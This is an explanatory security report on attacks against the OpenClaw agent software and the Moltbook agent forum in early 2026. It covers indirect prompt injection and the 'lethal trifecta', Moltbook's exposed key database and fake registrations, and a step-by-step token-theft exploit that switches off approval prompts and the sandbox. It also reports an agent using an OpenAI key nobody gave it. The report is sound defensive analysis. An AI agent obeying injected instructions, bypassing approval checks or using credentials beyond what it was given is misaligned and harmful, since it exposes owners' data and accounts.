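# Attacks on AI agent platforms soon after launch, and how such platforms can be secured

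## What agent platforms are and how they came under attack in early 2026

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. A chatbot may run on the same model, but it only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent sends the email or deletes the file itself, often as one step in a long chain of actions that nobody watches. An agent platform is software or a service on which many agents run, meet or obtain add-ons.

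Two such platforms became popular in the last days of January 2026. OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January, is an internet forum where agents post and comment while humans watch. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw. Security researchers found serious weaknesses in both platforms almost immediately, and scammers were active around OpenClaw in the same week. The attacks are closely tied to how the software is built, so this section explains that first.

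### The parts of an OpenClaw agent

The gateway is one long-running process that connects the model, the user's chat apps and the tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single gateway per machine to which everything else connects: the desktop app, the browser page where the owner controls the agent, and any phones or other computers that share their camera, screen or location with the agent. By default the gateway listens only on the machine's local address, which computers elsewhere on the internet cannot reach. Anything that connects must present a password or a token, which is a secret string that the gateway accepts as proof of identity. Whoever holds the token can command the agent as its owner would. A new device normally also needs the owner's approval, although the gateway can automatically approve connections from the same machine.

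The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to the software and defences against them, describes a loop in which OpenClaw sends the model a text and the model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, OpenClaw runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model. The tools include the file system, the terminal and the browser, so a sentence in plain English can lead OpenClaw to run a command on the owner's computer.

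Skills extend what the agent can do. Each skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, for performing a task. Users shared thousands of them on ClawHub, the project's registry. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called skills a powerful plugin system and warned that they can steal users' cryptocurrency.

Between sessions the model itself retains nothing. What looks like a lasting character comes from text files in a folder called the workspace, which Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that runs several of these agents, calls the scaffold. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files. AGENTS.md holds standing instructions, SOUL.md the persona, and USER.md the owner's preferences; OpenClaw loads all of these at the start of every session. A daily log records what happened,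 and MEMORY.md keeps facts and decisions for the long term. These files are the agent's persistent memory, and the agent can write to them as well as read them. (Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate stack of caches and vector databases. In the project's own documentation memory is mostly plain text with a database to index it.)

The 15 January 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* (2026) warned that the agent's workspace was "not a hard sandbox". A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks a process can reach. Unless the owner turned sandboxing on, the agent's tools could open files anywhere on the machine.

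The last part is the heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up at which the agent checks for work without a request from its user. The default interval is 30 minutes (an hour with some Anthropic logins), and OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) shows that it was already 30 minutes on 16 January, before the surge in users. When the timer fires, the gateway sends the model a fixed message in place of a user message, with instructions to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards without showing the user. Each heartbeat is a full turn with all the usual tools, and by default it runs in the agent's main session with the conversation history loaded. HEARTBEAT.md is an ordinary workspace file that the agent can edit.

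Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to move a dentist's appointment to next week. The gateway receives the message, matches it to the owner's session and starts a turn. OpenClaw assembles one long text from the standing instructions, the persona, the notes about the owner, recent memory, the descriptions of available skills, the conversation so far and the new request. The model responds with a tool request, such as a search of the inbox for the clinic's last email. OpenClaw runs the search and adds the email to the text. The model then requests the clinic's booking page in the browser, chooses a slot, requests a calendar entry and writes a reply, which the gateway delivers to WhatsApp. The agent may also save a line in the day's log. Half an hour later, while the owner is asleep or at work, a heartbeat triggers the agent to check the inbox again, where it finds the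 clinic's confirmation and reports it.

The service is convenient, but the clinic's email and web page went into the same text as the owner's request, and the owner may not have looked at either.

### How agents join and use Moltbook

Moltbook resembles Reddit, with threads in topic groups called submolts. An owner enrols an agent by sending it a link to a skill file on moltbook.com and telling it to follow the instructions. According to Willison, the agent downloads four files into its skills folder, registers an account through Moltbook's programming interface (API) and gives the owner a link to claim it by posting on X. The agent then reads, posts and comments by sending commands to the API with its key for the site.

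The skill also tells the agent to add an entry to its heartbeat checklist. On 30 January, the entry said that if at least four hours had passed since the last visit, the agent should fetch a file of instructions from moltbook.com and follow it. Schlicht had told NBC News that agents checked in about every 30 minutes. Both figures may be right, since the heartbeat wakes an agent every half-hour and the Moltbook entry takes effect only after four hours, though owners could set other intervals. Either way, many agents regularly fetched instructions from one website. Willison commented that everyone had better hope the site's owner never turned on them and nobody broke into the site.

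The site grew very quickly, but its membership figures are unreliable. *Dissecting the Internet's Most Novel Creature*, a crawl of the forum by the investor Tunguz, found that posts rose from 42 to 36,905 a day within 72 hours. Moltbook later claimed 1.5 million agents. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz traced those accounts to about 17,000 people, and that a Wiz researcher said he could register a million agents in minutes. Posts per day is a reasonably good measure of activity on the site, but the number of accounts is almost no guide to how many separate agents, with separate owners and data, were behind them.

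### A timeline of the first twelve weeks

Reports from these weeks mix three grades of evidence. A disclosed weakness is a flaw that somebody has found and reported. In a demonstrated exploit, researchers have shown that an attacker can use the flaw. In an observed attack, somebody has used it against real victims.

Early reports on OpenClaw use all five of the project's names. Willison (2026) reconstructed their order from its version history: Warelay, CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot, OpenClaw. The change to Moltbot followed a trademark complaint from Anthropic, whose model Claude had inspired the name Clawdbot. The usual measure of the project's popularity is its number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) dates most of the surge to about a week before 29 January. However, a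 star is a bookmark, and many people who star a project never install it.

Sources used different methods to count the gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* credits the first discovery to the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for the title of the control page. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, reported much the same exposure four days later. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) also counted by page title, on a single day. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* covers nearly two weeks, so its figure would be higher than a one-day count even if the number of installations had not changed. A matching page title also proves only that the control page responds,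 not that it opens without a token. Xcitium asserts that attackers were already exploiting the gateways, but O'Reilly's search establishes only that they were exposed, and the table's grade is based on that exposure.

OpenClaw recounts in its own chronicle how, during the renaming of 27 January, bots seized an account name on X within seconds and Steinberger's personal GitHub name within minutes. The squatter on X immediately posted a cryptocurrency wallet address. The chronicle now gives the stolen X name as @openclaw, which the project had not yet adopted, apparently because someone later replaced the old names throughout. It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* gives it as @clawdbot, which makes more sense. The demonstration with a backdoored add-on comes from 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

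| Date | Event | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Nov 2025 | Steinberger publishes the first code, as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages (Willison) | |
| 3 Dec 2025 | The project becomes CLAWDIS. Steinberger's own agent posts a listing of his folders in a group chat (OpenClaw) | Disclosed weakness |
| 4 Jan 2026 | The project becomes Clawdbot | |
| 23 Jan | O'Reilly finds hundreds of gateways open to the internet; the count later passes 900 (Xcitium) | Disclosed weakness |
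| 27 Jan | The project becomes Moltbot, and bots seize its account names (OpenClaw) | Observed attack |
| Late Jan | O'Reilly shows that a backdoored add-on can compromise an agent (404 Media) | Demonstrated exploit |
| 28 Jan | Schlicht launches Moltbook | |
| 29 Jan | The code has over 85,000 stars (Palo Alto Networks) | |
| 30 Jan | The project becomes OpenClaw, with over 114,000 stars; Moltbook displays a count of 32,912 agents (Willison) | |
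| 31 Jan | Censys counts 21,639 reachable installations (Censys) | Disclosed weakness |
| 31 Jan | Press reports reveal that Moltbook's database is open to outsiders | Disclosed weakness |
| By 3 Feb | The security project OpenSourceMalware finds 14 malicious skills on ClawHub (Nolan) | Observed attack |
| 8 Feb | A count that began on 27 January ends above 30,000 reachable installations (Cruz) | Disclosed weakness |
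| 14 Feb | Steinberger announces that he will join OpenAI and that a foundation will take over the project | |

Tenable (2026) also reports that the firm depthfirst found a flaw in the control interface, CVE-2026-25253, and that another firm, Koi, found a few hundred more malicious skills.

One episode fits none of the grades. Morph's *Clawdbot* (2026) relays a finding by the security firm Malwarebytes that a copy of the project's code, controlled by someone else, was clean. Malwarebytes nevertheless interpreted the copy as preparation for a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install in good faith. The attacker would first win users with a harmless clone, then send them a malicious update. This interpretation may well be correct, but it is an inference about someone's intentions.

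### How quickly attackers arrived, and why

O'Reilly's discovery came sixty days after the first code. If the surge in popularity began around 22 January, as Palo Alto Networks' "about a week" implies, the first serious disclosure came about a day later. The first observed attack was on 27 January, and malicious skills were on ClawHub by 3 February, about twelve days into the surge. Moltbook had existed for three days when reports of its open database appeared.

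These intervals measure the time from publicity to discovery, not the age of the flaws. Some gateways had presumably been open since December without anyone looking for them. The bots of 27 January stole the project's name to sell cryptocurrency to its admirers, and did not attack any agents. The first recorded attack on the software's users came through malicious skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, so both groups of attackers targeted similar victims.

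Fast growth explains much of this. By the end of January, a malicious skill could reach many newcomers who could not yet tell the real project from an imitation, where in December it would have reached only a few hobbyists. The project also changed its name twice in four days, which made imitations even harder to spot. One of the malicious skills appeared on ClawHub's front page and led casual users to paste a command that downloaded harmful scripts.

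The most common criticism is that the defaults were insecure, which is true of the sandbox but not of the network settings. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), a summary of O'Reilly's findings, blames misconfiguration and leftover development settings for the open gateways. But the gateway listened locally by default, as Censys points out, and the project told users who needed remote access to use an encrypted tunnel. Thousands of owners put their gateways on the public internet anyway, which the product made too easy and Cruz calls "remarkably easy" to do. The sandbox default was worse, because an owner who changed nothing got an agent with free access to the machine.

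AI-written code is a plausible cause in Moltbook's case, though it explains little about the open gateways. Schlicht said publicly that he had not written any of the site's code himself and had directed an AI assistant to build it, a practice known as vibe coding. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan that his firm had found the same simple database error in many other vibe-coded applications. He saw a pattern of apps going from idea to worldwide audience within hours without anyone with security experience looking at them. But his observation includes no comparison with human-written sites, and hurried programmers have left databases open for decades. Wiz's examples therefore don't show whether AI-written sites have this error more often or merely reach the public faster.

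The strongest reason for the attacks is probably that agent platforms hold many valuable credentials in one place. An assistant that manages someone's mail, chats and calendar needs credentials for all of them, and OpenClaw stores these with the saved conversations and configuration in one folder tree on one machine. The open gateways exposed API keys, bot tokens and login secrets for other services, and in some cases gave full administrative control of the computer. An agent may also use keys that nobody gave it for the task. Willison mentions an OpenClaw agent that received a voice message it could not process, found an OpenAI key on the machine and used it to have the recording transcribed. This pleased the owner, but an attacker controlling the agent could have found the same key.

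It's FOSS reports that within days of the surge, the entrepreneur Rahul Sood publicly warned that malicious PDFs or emails might trick the assistant into running hidden commands. People installed it anyway because it did useful things that no safer product did. Willison expected them to keep taking bigger risks until something terrible happened.

### Entry points, assets and attackers

An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out. Wang and colleagues sort the threats to OpenClaw into a cognition layer (what the model reads and remembers), an execution layer (skills, tools and code) and an interaction layer (channels, credentials and contact with other agents). To understand particular incidents, it helps to be more specific and ask what an attacker reaches first, who can reach it, and what it gives access to.

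| Entry point | Who can use it | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's database | Anyone who finds a working key to it | Every member agent's API key, owners' email addresses, private messages |
| The gateway's control interface | Anyone who can reach it and has, or can bypass, the token | Whatever the agent can do, plus stored credentials and conversations |
| Text the agent reads | Anyone who can email the owner, publish a web page or post on a forum | Private data and accounts, through the agent's own tools |
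| Memory files | Anyone whose text or skill has already influenced the agent once | The agent's behaviour in later sessions |
| Skills | Anyone who can publish on the registry | Files, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets on the owner's machine |
| Other agents | Anyone who runs or has hijacked an agent on the same network | The data and tools of every agent that reads its messages |

The platform's operator is also a possible attacker. On Moltbook, the operator, or an intruder with the operator's access, could change one file and have thousands of agents fetch it on their next visit. The assets at risk also include other people's trust in the agent, which writes from its owner's accounts, so recipients assume its messages come from the owner. An intruder on an ordinary computer has to work harder to gain that trust.

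The effort required varies widely from row to row. Exploiting a software flaw in the gateway takes some expertise, but anyone who knows the address can send an email.

### The lethal trifecta

That cheapest route is the subject of Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, written seven months before OpenClaw's surge. An agent is open to data theft, he argues, when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. (The usual term for sending private data to a place the attacker can read is exfiltration.)

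The argument rests on the fact that language models cannot reliably distinguish one person's instructions from another's. Models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they receive the owner's request and a stranger's email as parts of one sequence. If the email contains an order to forward the owner's password-reset messages to some address, the model may carry out the order as if the owner had sent it. An attack that places instructions in content the agent reads is called indirect prompt injection. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, stresses that models behave differently from one run to the next, so such an attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

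The three capabilities are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, one that reads only its owner's words never receives the attacker's instructions, and one with no outward channel can collect the data but cannot send it to the attacker. Willison's example of a single tool with all three is a connector for GitHub, through which an agent could read public bug reports (which anyone can write), open private code and publish proposed changes. He lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had found the same kind of vulnerability since 2023, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. Most of the vendors had fixed it quickly, usually by blocking the outward channel, but an owner who assembles an agent from parts has no vendor to do this.

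The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete a mailbox or corrupt a file if an attacker instructs it to.

Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* applies the idea to OpenClaw agents in general, and an agent that joins Moltbook meets all three conditions directly. It already has access to private data, because an assistant that can't read mail and files is of little use. Moltbook supplies the untrusted content, because strangers write every post and comment. It also gives the agent a way to send data out, since the site exists for agents to post and an attacker can read whatever they post. The heartbeat then removes the last accidental protection, because a person no longer has to ask the agent to open the page. Willison named OpenClaw and similar software as his current pick for "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", referring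 to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after managers had grown used to a known fault. (Nolan attaches the remark to Moltbook, but Willison made it about the assistant software.) Some owners bought a separate Mac Mini so that the agent could not wreck their main computer, but then connected it to their private email.

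## How Moltbook's database exposed every agent's key

Moltbook gave every agent that joined its own API key and kept all the keys in one database. In the site's first days, anyone could read and change that database by using a separate, public key found in the code of the site's web pages. This was possible because Moltbook lacked a standard protection called row-level security.

### Why a public database key is normally safe

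Moltbook ran on Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets the page in a visitor's browser query them directly. On an older kind of website, the browser talks only to the site's own server, which holds the database password, decides what the visitor may see and sends back a finished page. Querying the database from the browser spares the developer much of the work of writing a server, but the browser then needs its own key. Visitors can read anything a page sends to their browser, so this key can't be secret, and Supabase calls it the publishable key.

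The publishable key identifies the project, and row-level security controls access to its data. The developer attaches rules to each table, and the database checks every row against them before returning or changing it. After a visitor signs in, the browser adds a signed token with the visitor's identity to each request, and the database applies the rules to that identity. A rule for private messages might allow access only to the sender and the recipient. Under that rule, a stranger who copies the key from the page and requests other people's messages gets an empty list. Supabase's *Securing your data* therefore describes the publishable key as safe to expose as long as row-level security is on.

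With row-level security off, the database has no rules to check, so anyone can use the same key from the page to access every row. Expo, which makes tools for building mobile apps, warns in its Supabase guide that anyone with the address and the key can query the database, and that row-level security is what keeps the data private. According to n1n's *Moltbook Leak Analysis*, a post on a vendor's blog, new tables start with row-level security off, and a table that has it on but has no rules is closed to everybody. A developer who forgets the rules therefore notices at once because the site breaks, but forgetting to turn on row-level security is easier to miss because the site still works.

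### How O'Reilly and Wiz found the open database

O'Reilly, who had found the open OpenClaw gateways a week earlier, was already in contact with Schlicht about a different weakness. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reports that he had used it to trick Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, into signing up for a Moltbook account, and that he offered to help fix it. Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI", and asked for whatever O'Reilly had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI. After a day without a reply, he came across the database's address and publishable key in the code of Moltbook's website. With them he could read the whole table of agents, including their secret API keys. 404 Media viewed the list and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the flaw to update his Moltbook account.

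Wiz found the same error independently, and its *Hacking Moltbook* is the fullest account of it. Its researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found the publishable key in the JavaScript sent to every visitor's browser. They note that this was not yet a failure, since the key is supposed to be there. They then asked the database for a few agents' names and API keys. A protected database would have returned nothing or an error, but Moltbook's returned the keys of the site's most popular agents. Next they requested tables that didn't exist, and the error messages included the names of tables that did. They used these names and a query interface feature that lists the database's structure to build a complete map of about 4.75 million records.

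O'Reilly discovered the open database on 31 January, and Wiz reported it the same day. 404 Media changed an account and Wiz later changed a post, which showed that the database could be exploited.

### What the database gave away

| Data | Amount | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' API keys | About 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
| Claim tokens and verification codes | One set for each agent | Claim an agent before its real owner did |
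| Private conversations | 4,060 | Read them and use any passwords or keys in them |
| Owners' records | More than 17,000 | Connect agents to people's names, X accounts and, in some cases, email addresses |
| Early-access sign-ups | 29,631 | Send spam or fraudulent emails |

A Moltbook key controls an agent's account on Moltbook but doesn't open the gateway on the owner's computer, so 404 Media's headline that anyone could take control of any agent needs qualifying. A thief who wanted the owner's files would still have had to get the agent to act on something it read. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), an analysis for the identity company Okta, calls the database error a side issue compared with the access that people give their agents at home.

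Still, some accounts were worth stealing for their own sake. O'Reilly's example is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI with 1.9 million followers on X, whose agent's key was in the table with the others. A thief could have posted cryptocurrency scams that seemed to come from him. Owners could do nothing to prevent this. Moltbook's instructions to agents, in the copy at Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook*, warn them never to send their key to another site, because "Your API key is your identity", but the database exposed the keys even of agents that followed this instruction.

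The damage extended beyond Moltbook because agents had sent one another keys to OpenAI's services in plain text, in some messages that their owners assumed were private. Anyone who copied such a key could run OpenAI's models at the owner's expense. Moltbook could not cancel the key, so the owner had to find out about the leak and cancel it at OpenAI.

Most of the published counts of email addresses are consistent with each other. Wiz gives a total of 35,000, of which 29,631 belonged to people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers. Reuters, in a story reprinted by the trade magazine Carrier Management, reported the addresses of "more than 6,000 owners". Together these make a little over 35,600, which agrees with Wiz's total if Wiz rounded down and few people were on both lists. Since the owners' table had more than 17,000 entries, most owners apparently had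 no email address on file. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* gives a lower total, as does AIMultiple, which takes its figure of 25,000 from an early public disclosure. Both were probably partial counts.

### Why write access was worse than the leak

Besides reading the secrets in Moltbook's database, an outsider could change the posts that agents read, and those agents had access to mail, files and terminals. Wiz tested this without logging in, by replacing the title and text of an existing post with a notice about responsible disclosure.

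Anyone could already post hostile instructions on Moltbook by registering an agent, but a new post from an unknown account may go unread. With write access, an attacker could have inserted the instructions into posts at the top of the front page, under the names of agents with established reputations. The attacker could also have altered votes and the karma scores those reputations were based on.

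O'Reilly described a more insidious attack to Gizmodo (*It Turns Out 'Social Media for AI Agents' Is a Security Nightmare*). Agents read their own earlier posts when they reconnect, so an attacker with an agent's key could plant instructions in that history, and the agent would mistake them for its own writing. He offered this as a scenario, not a test result.

Wiz apparently could not change the instruction file that agents regularly fetched from moltbook.com, since it does not mention the file among the things it could change.

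### Four fixes in three hours

Wiz published the times of its exchange with Moltbook's maintainer on the night of 31 January.

| Time (UTC) | Step | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz makes contact through X | Everything |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the open table of agents | Everything |
| 23:29 | First fix closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators | Private messages, notifications, votes and follows; editing of posts |
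| 00:13 | Second fix closes messages, notifications, votes and follows | Editing of posts |
| 00:44 | Third fix blocks editing | Early-access sign-ups, identity checks and developers' apps |
| 01:00 | Fourth fix closes the remaining tables | Nothing that Wiz could find |

The fixes took three hours and twelve minutes, which is fast for a Saturday night, but each covered only what somebody had already noticed. The first secured the table Wiz had reported and two others, but missed the private messages. The second stopped outsiders from reading those messages but still let them rewrite public posts, a flaw Wiz discovered at 00:31. The third stopped the rewriting, but six minutes later Wiz found three more readable tables, one of which held the 29,631 email addresses. Anyone could therefore still alter the posts agents read for an hour and a quarter after the first fix had secured the agents'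 keys.

Wiz calls this iterative hardening and considers it common on new platforms. That seems generous, because the four fixes mostly repaired the same omission in different tables. (The third also left Wiz unable to restore the post it had edited, and Moltbook deleted it a few hours later.)

### What happened to the stolen keys, if anyone stole them

No published account identifies anyone who used the open database maliciously. The only parties known to have accessed it are O'Reilly, 404 Media and Wiz, and Wiz says it deleted all the data it accessed. This is weak evidence that nobody misused the database, because the tables may have been open since the launch on 28 January, and two separate parties found them within a day of each other without much effort. A post sent with a stolen key would also have looked like any other post from that agent.

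Closing the tables did not help against keys that somebody had already copied. The normal response is to cancel every key and issue new ones, but Moltbook had no good way to deliver them. Agents identified themselves by key alone, and owners had no web page where they could log in and request a new one. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* describes two solutions that O'Reilly proposed. Moltbook could let each agent exchange its old key for a new one during a grace period, or it could email new keys to the owners. But a thief with an old key could exchange it before the real agent did, and email would have reached only the minority of owners with an address on file, provided nobody had tampered with the addresses.

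O'Reilly told Gizmodo that he assumed Moltbook had not replaced the keys, but he was probably speaking before the site did so. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study of two weeks of activity on the site, Li (2026) reports that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and that every agent had to authenticate again when it returned on 3 February. (Li dates the start of the shutdown to both 31 January and 1 February; the later date fits the 44 hours better.) The reset made the old keys useless, but it had the drawback O'Reilly had predicted. Li found that three quarters of the agents that had posted on a regular schedule in the first part of the study did not post in the second. Li suspects that these were abandoned experiments, but some may have been agents whose owners never noticed that the key had stopped working.

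### Who stands behind an agent

Even before Moltbook's keys leaked, a valid key proved only that the sender held it, not that the sender was an AI agent or that an identifiable person was responsible for the sender.

Moltbook set no limit on registrations. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Nagli told the Associated Press his own agent had registered a million users. Neowin puts the number at more than 400,000 and The Daily Wire at about 500,000, perhaps because he kept registering accounts. By any of these counts, one researcher's test accounts made up at least a quarter of the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised.

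This also undermines a well-known statistic from Wiz, which counted 17,000 owners, calculated an average of 88 agents per person, and concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". According to O'Reilly, owners had verified only a little over 16,000 accounts, or about one per owner. Almost all the other accounts had no confirmed owner, and a large share of them were Nagli's. Some people surely did run fleets, but the average of 88 isn't evidence of that.

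People could also post without an agent, since anyone with a key could send text straight to Moltbook's API. Gizmodo mentions a program on GitHub built for this. An owner could also tell an agent exactly what to write, which no technical check would detect. But the heartbeat lets an agent post while its owner is asleep. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes the view that nothing on the site happened "without explicit human direction", which goes too far if it means every post.

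Li tried to measure how much of the activity was autonomous. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, and human intervention makes them uneven. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. Li classified the 15.3% of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced.

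These percentages are rough at best. An agent can also post unevenly because its laptop goes to sleep, and Li's timing classes showed no association with post content or owner type. The main evidence for the method comes from the shutdown, but the paper contradicts itself about which agents returned first. It describes the irregular, human-operated agents returning first in one passage and the regular agents returning first in another.

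Li's evidence of flooding is much firmer. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of all comments in the first part of the study. Almost all of these appeared on 5 February, two days after the reset, which had replaced the keys but evidently hadn't stopped anyone from posting at machine speed. Moltbook later imposed limits, which ClawHub's *Moltbook Publisher*, a third-party add-on, lists as one comment every 20 seconds and 50 a day. At 50 a day, the busiest of the four accounts would have needed two and a half years to post its comments. But a limit per account only helps if accounts are hard to get. When the security firm Zenity Labs later ran an experiment on the site, its researchers found the rule of one agent per human trivial to bypass, as The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports.

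In February, Moltbook also introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to let programs through and keep people out. Before a post becomes visible, the agent may have to solve an arithmetic problem in garbled text. One example, full of stray capitals and symbols, describes a lobster that swims at 24 centimetres per second and slows by seven. A language model can read this at once, but a person is supposed to run out of time. Trusted agents skip the test, according to the copy of Moltbook's instructions on skills.cat.

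A person can hand the puzzle to a chatbot. Commenters in the online discussion *Prove you are a robot* raised this objection to another service's puzzle. ClawHub offers an add-on, *Moltbook Verification Solver*, that solves Moltbook's version automatically, and the registry's own security review warns that it can defeat a check against abuse. The puzzle may slow down a crude spam script. But even if nobody could cheat, a correct answer would show only that a language model had solved some arithmetic, and one person could still run a thousand agents and dictate every word they posted.

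### What would have prevented each failure

O'Reilly told 404 Media that two database commands would have protected the API keys. Those commands would not have protected the private messages or the early-access list, which were in other tables. It is safer to deny access to every table and then allow only what the public pages need, such as reading posts, so that any table the developer forgets stays closed. Moltbook could also have kept its sensitive tables away from the browser. Supabase lets a site switch off its direct interface and query the database from a server, though the server then has to check permissions itself.

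Moltbook could have stored a hash of each key instead of the key itself. A hash is a value that is easy to compute from the key but practically impossible to reverse if the key is long and random. When an agent presents its key, the service hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copied the table would then have had 1.5 million hashes and no working keys. Hashing alone would not have been enough, because an attacker with write access could replace an agent's hash with the hash of a key the attacker had chosen.

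Limiting registrations per network address and per owner would have stopped a simple loop from creating a million accounts. A determined attacker can rent many addresses, so such limits make mass registration more expensive but don't prevent it.

To cancel all keys at once, a platform needs another way to recognise each owner, such as a confirmed email address or a web login, and has to set it up at registration. Kirk would go further and give agents short-lived tokens, issued by an intermediary on behalf of a real user, so that a stolen token soon expires.

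Moltbook let people prove they owned an agent by claiming it with a post on X, but more than 1.4 million accounts remained unclaimed, and Moltbook exposed the codes for claiming them. It could have kept agents from posting until someone claimed them. Even then, a claim would only link an agent to an X account. That is enough to ban repeat offenders, but it doesn't establish who writes the posts.

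### AI-written code or missing review

Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak, like his colleague Nagli, blamed vibe coding. Wiz's report adds, more specifically, that current AI tools do not work out who should have access to what on a developer's behalf, so a person still has to check the configuration.

O'Reilly is less inclined to blame the AI. Discussing the flaws he had found a few days earlier in OpenClaw and its registry, he told 404 Media that experienced developers have always overlooked such things too. Wiz's own comparison of Moltbook's error to an earlier data leak at DeepSeek supports him, since DeepSeek is an AI company with plenty of professional engineers.

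The lack of a security review seems a more direct cause of the exposure than the way Moltbook was built. Wiz took only minutes to find the key and see what it opened, and anyone who ran the same check before launch would have found it too. But the way the site was built helps explain why nobody checked. O'Reilly notes that vibe coders like Supabase because its visual interface lets them avoid database commands. Schlicht, who had written none of the code, could launch the site without learning that row-level security existed. When O'Reilly offered him help, he proposed passing it on to the AI.

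Wiz suggests that AI assistants turn on row-level security by default and that hosting services scan new sites for unsafe configurations. Either measure would have caught Moltbook's error, and a scan would also catch it on a site written by hand.

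## How attackers take over an agent through its control interface

An attacker who has the token of an OpenClaw gateway can command the agent and so gain access to the owner's computer, which a stolen Moltbook key did not allow. A web flaw that would compromise one account on another site can therefore give an attacker the owner's mail, files and terminal.

### What the token allows

OpenClaw's control interface is a web page on the owner's machine. The owner enters the token once, and the page stores it in the browser for later visits. The page then exchanges messages with the gateway over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so either side can send at any time. These messages can carry chat, change the configuration, set which actions need the owner's approval, or run a command in the terminal.

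An intruder with the token hardly needs to know these commands. Cruz simply asked the agent on a test installation for its configuration file. The answer did not include the Anthropic API key, so Cruz asked again, and the agent searched configuration files and environment variables until it found the key.

Attackers could enter some gateways without stealing anything. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token, which a guessing program would find immediately. Versions released before the last name change could also run without authentication. Tenable describes a login bypass on machines with a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to the gateway. These requests seem to the gateway to come from the machine itself, so it doesn't require a login.

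### A link that gives away the token

Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-25253 even when the owner had set a strong token and kept the gateway off the internet. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the control page did three things that are harmless separately: it accepted and saved a new gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address as soon as it loaded, and sent the stored token when it connected. If the owner opened a link to their own control page that gave the attacker's server as the gateway address, the page therefore sent the token to the attacker.

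If the gateway was on the public internet, the attacker could now log in. But most people ran OpenClaw on their own computer, where an outsider can't reach the gateway even with a valid token. The researcher at depthfirst used a second flaw to get around this.

Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data on another, a rule called the same-origin policy, but they don't apply it to WebSockets. The browser sends the server the requesting page's origin (the site it came from), and the server must accept or reject the connection. OpenClaw's gateway did not check the origin, so a page on the attacker's site, running in the owner's browser, could connect to the gateway on the owner's machine. This kind of attack is called cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

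The whole attack runs as follows:

1. The owner visits the attacker's page.
2. A script on the page opens the owner's control page in a background window, with the attacker's server as the gateway address. The control page sends the token there.
3. The script, still in the owner's browser, connects to the local gateway and presents the stolen token.
4. It switches off the prompts that ask the owner before dangerous commands. It also changes the setting that confines commands to a sandbox, so that they run directly on the machine.
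5. It tells the gateway to run a command of the attacker's choice.

All this happens in milliseconds, without the owner typing or approving anything. In the demonstration, the final command only wrote a word to a file. Step 4 required no flaw in the sandbox, because the token gave permission to administer the gateway and edit its approval rules.

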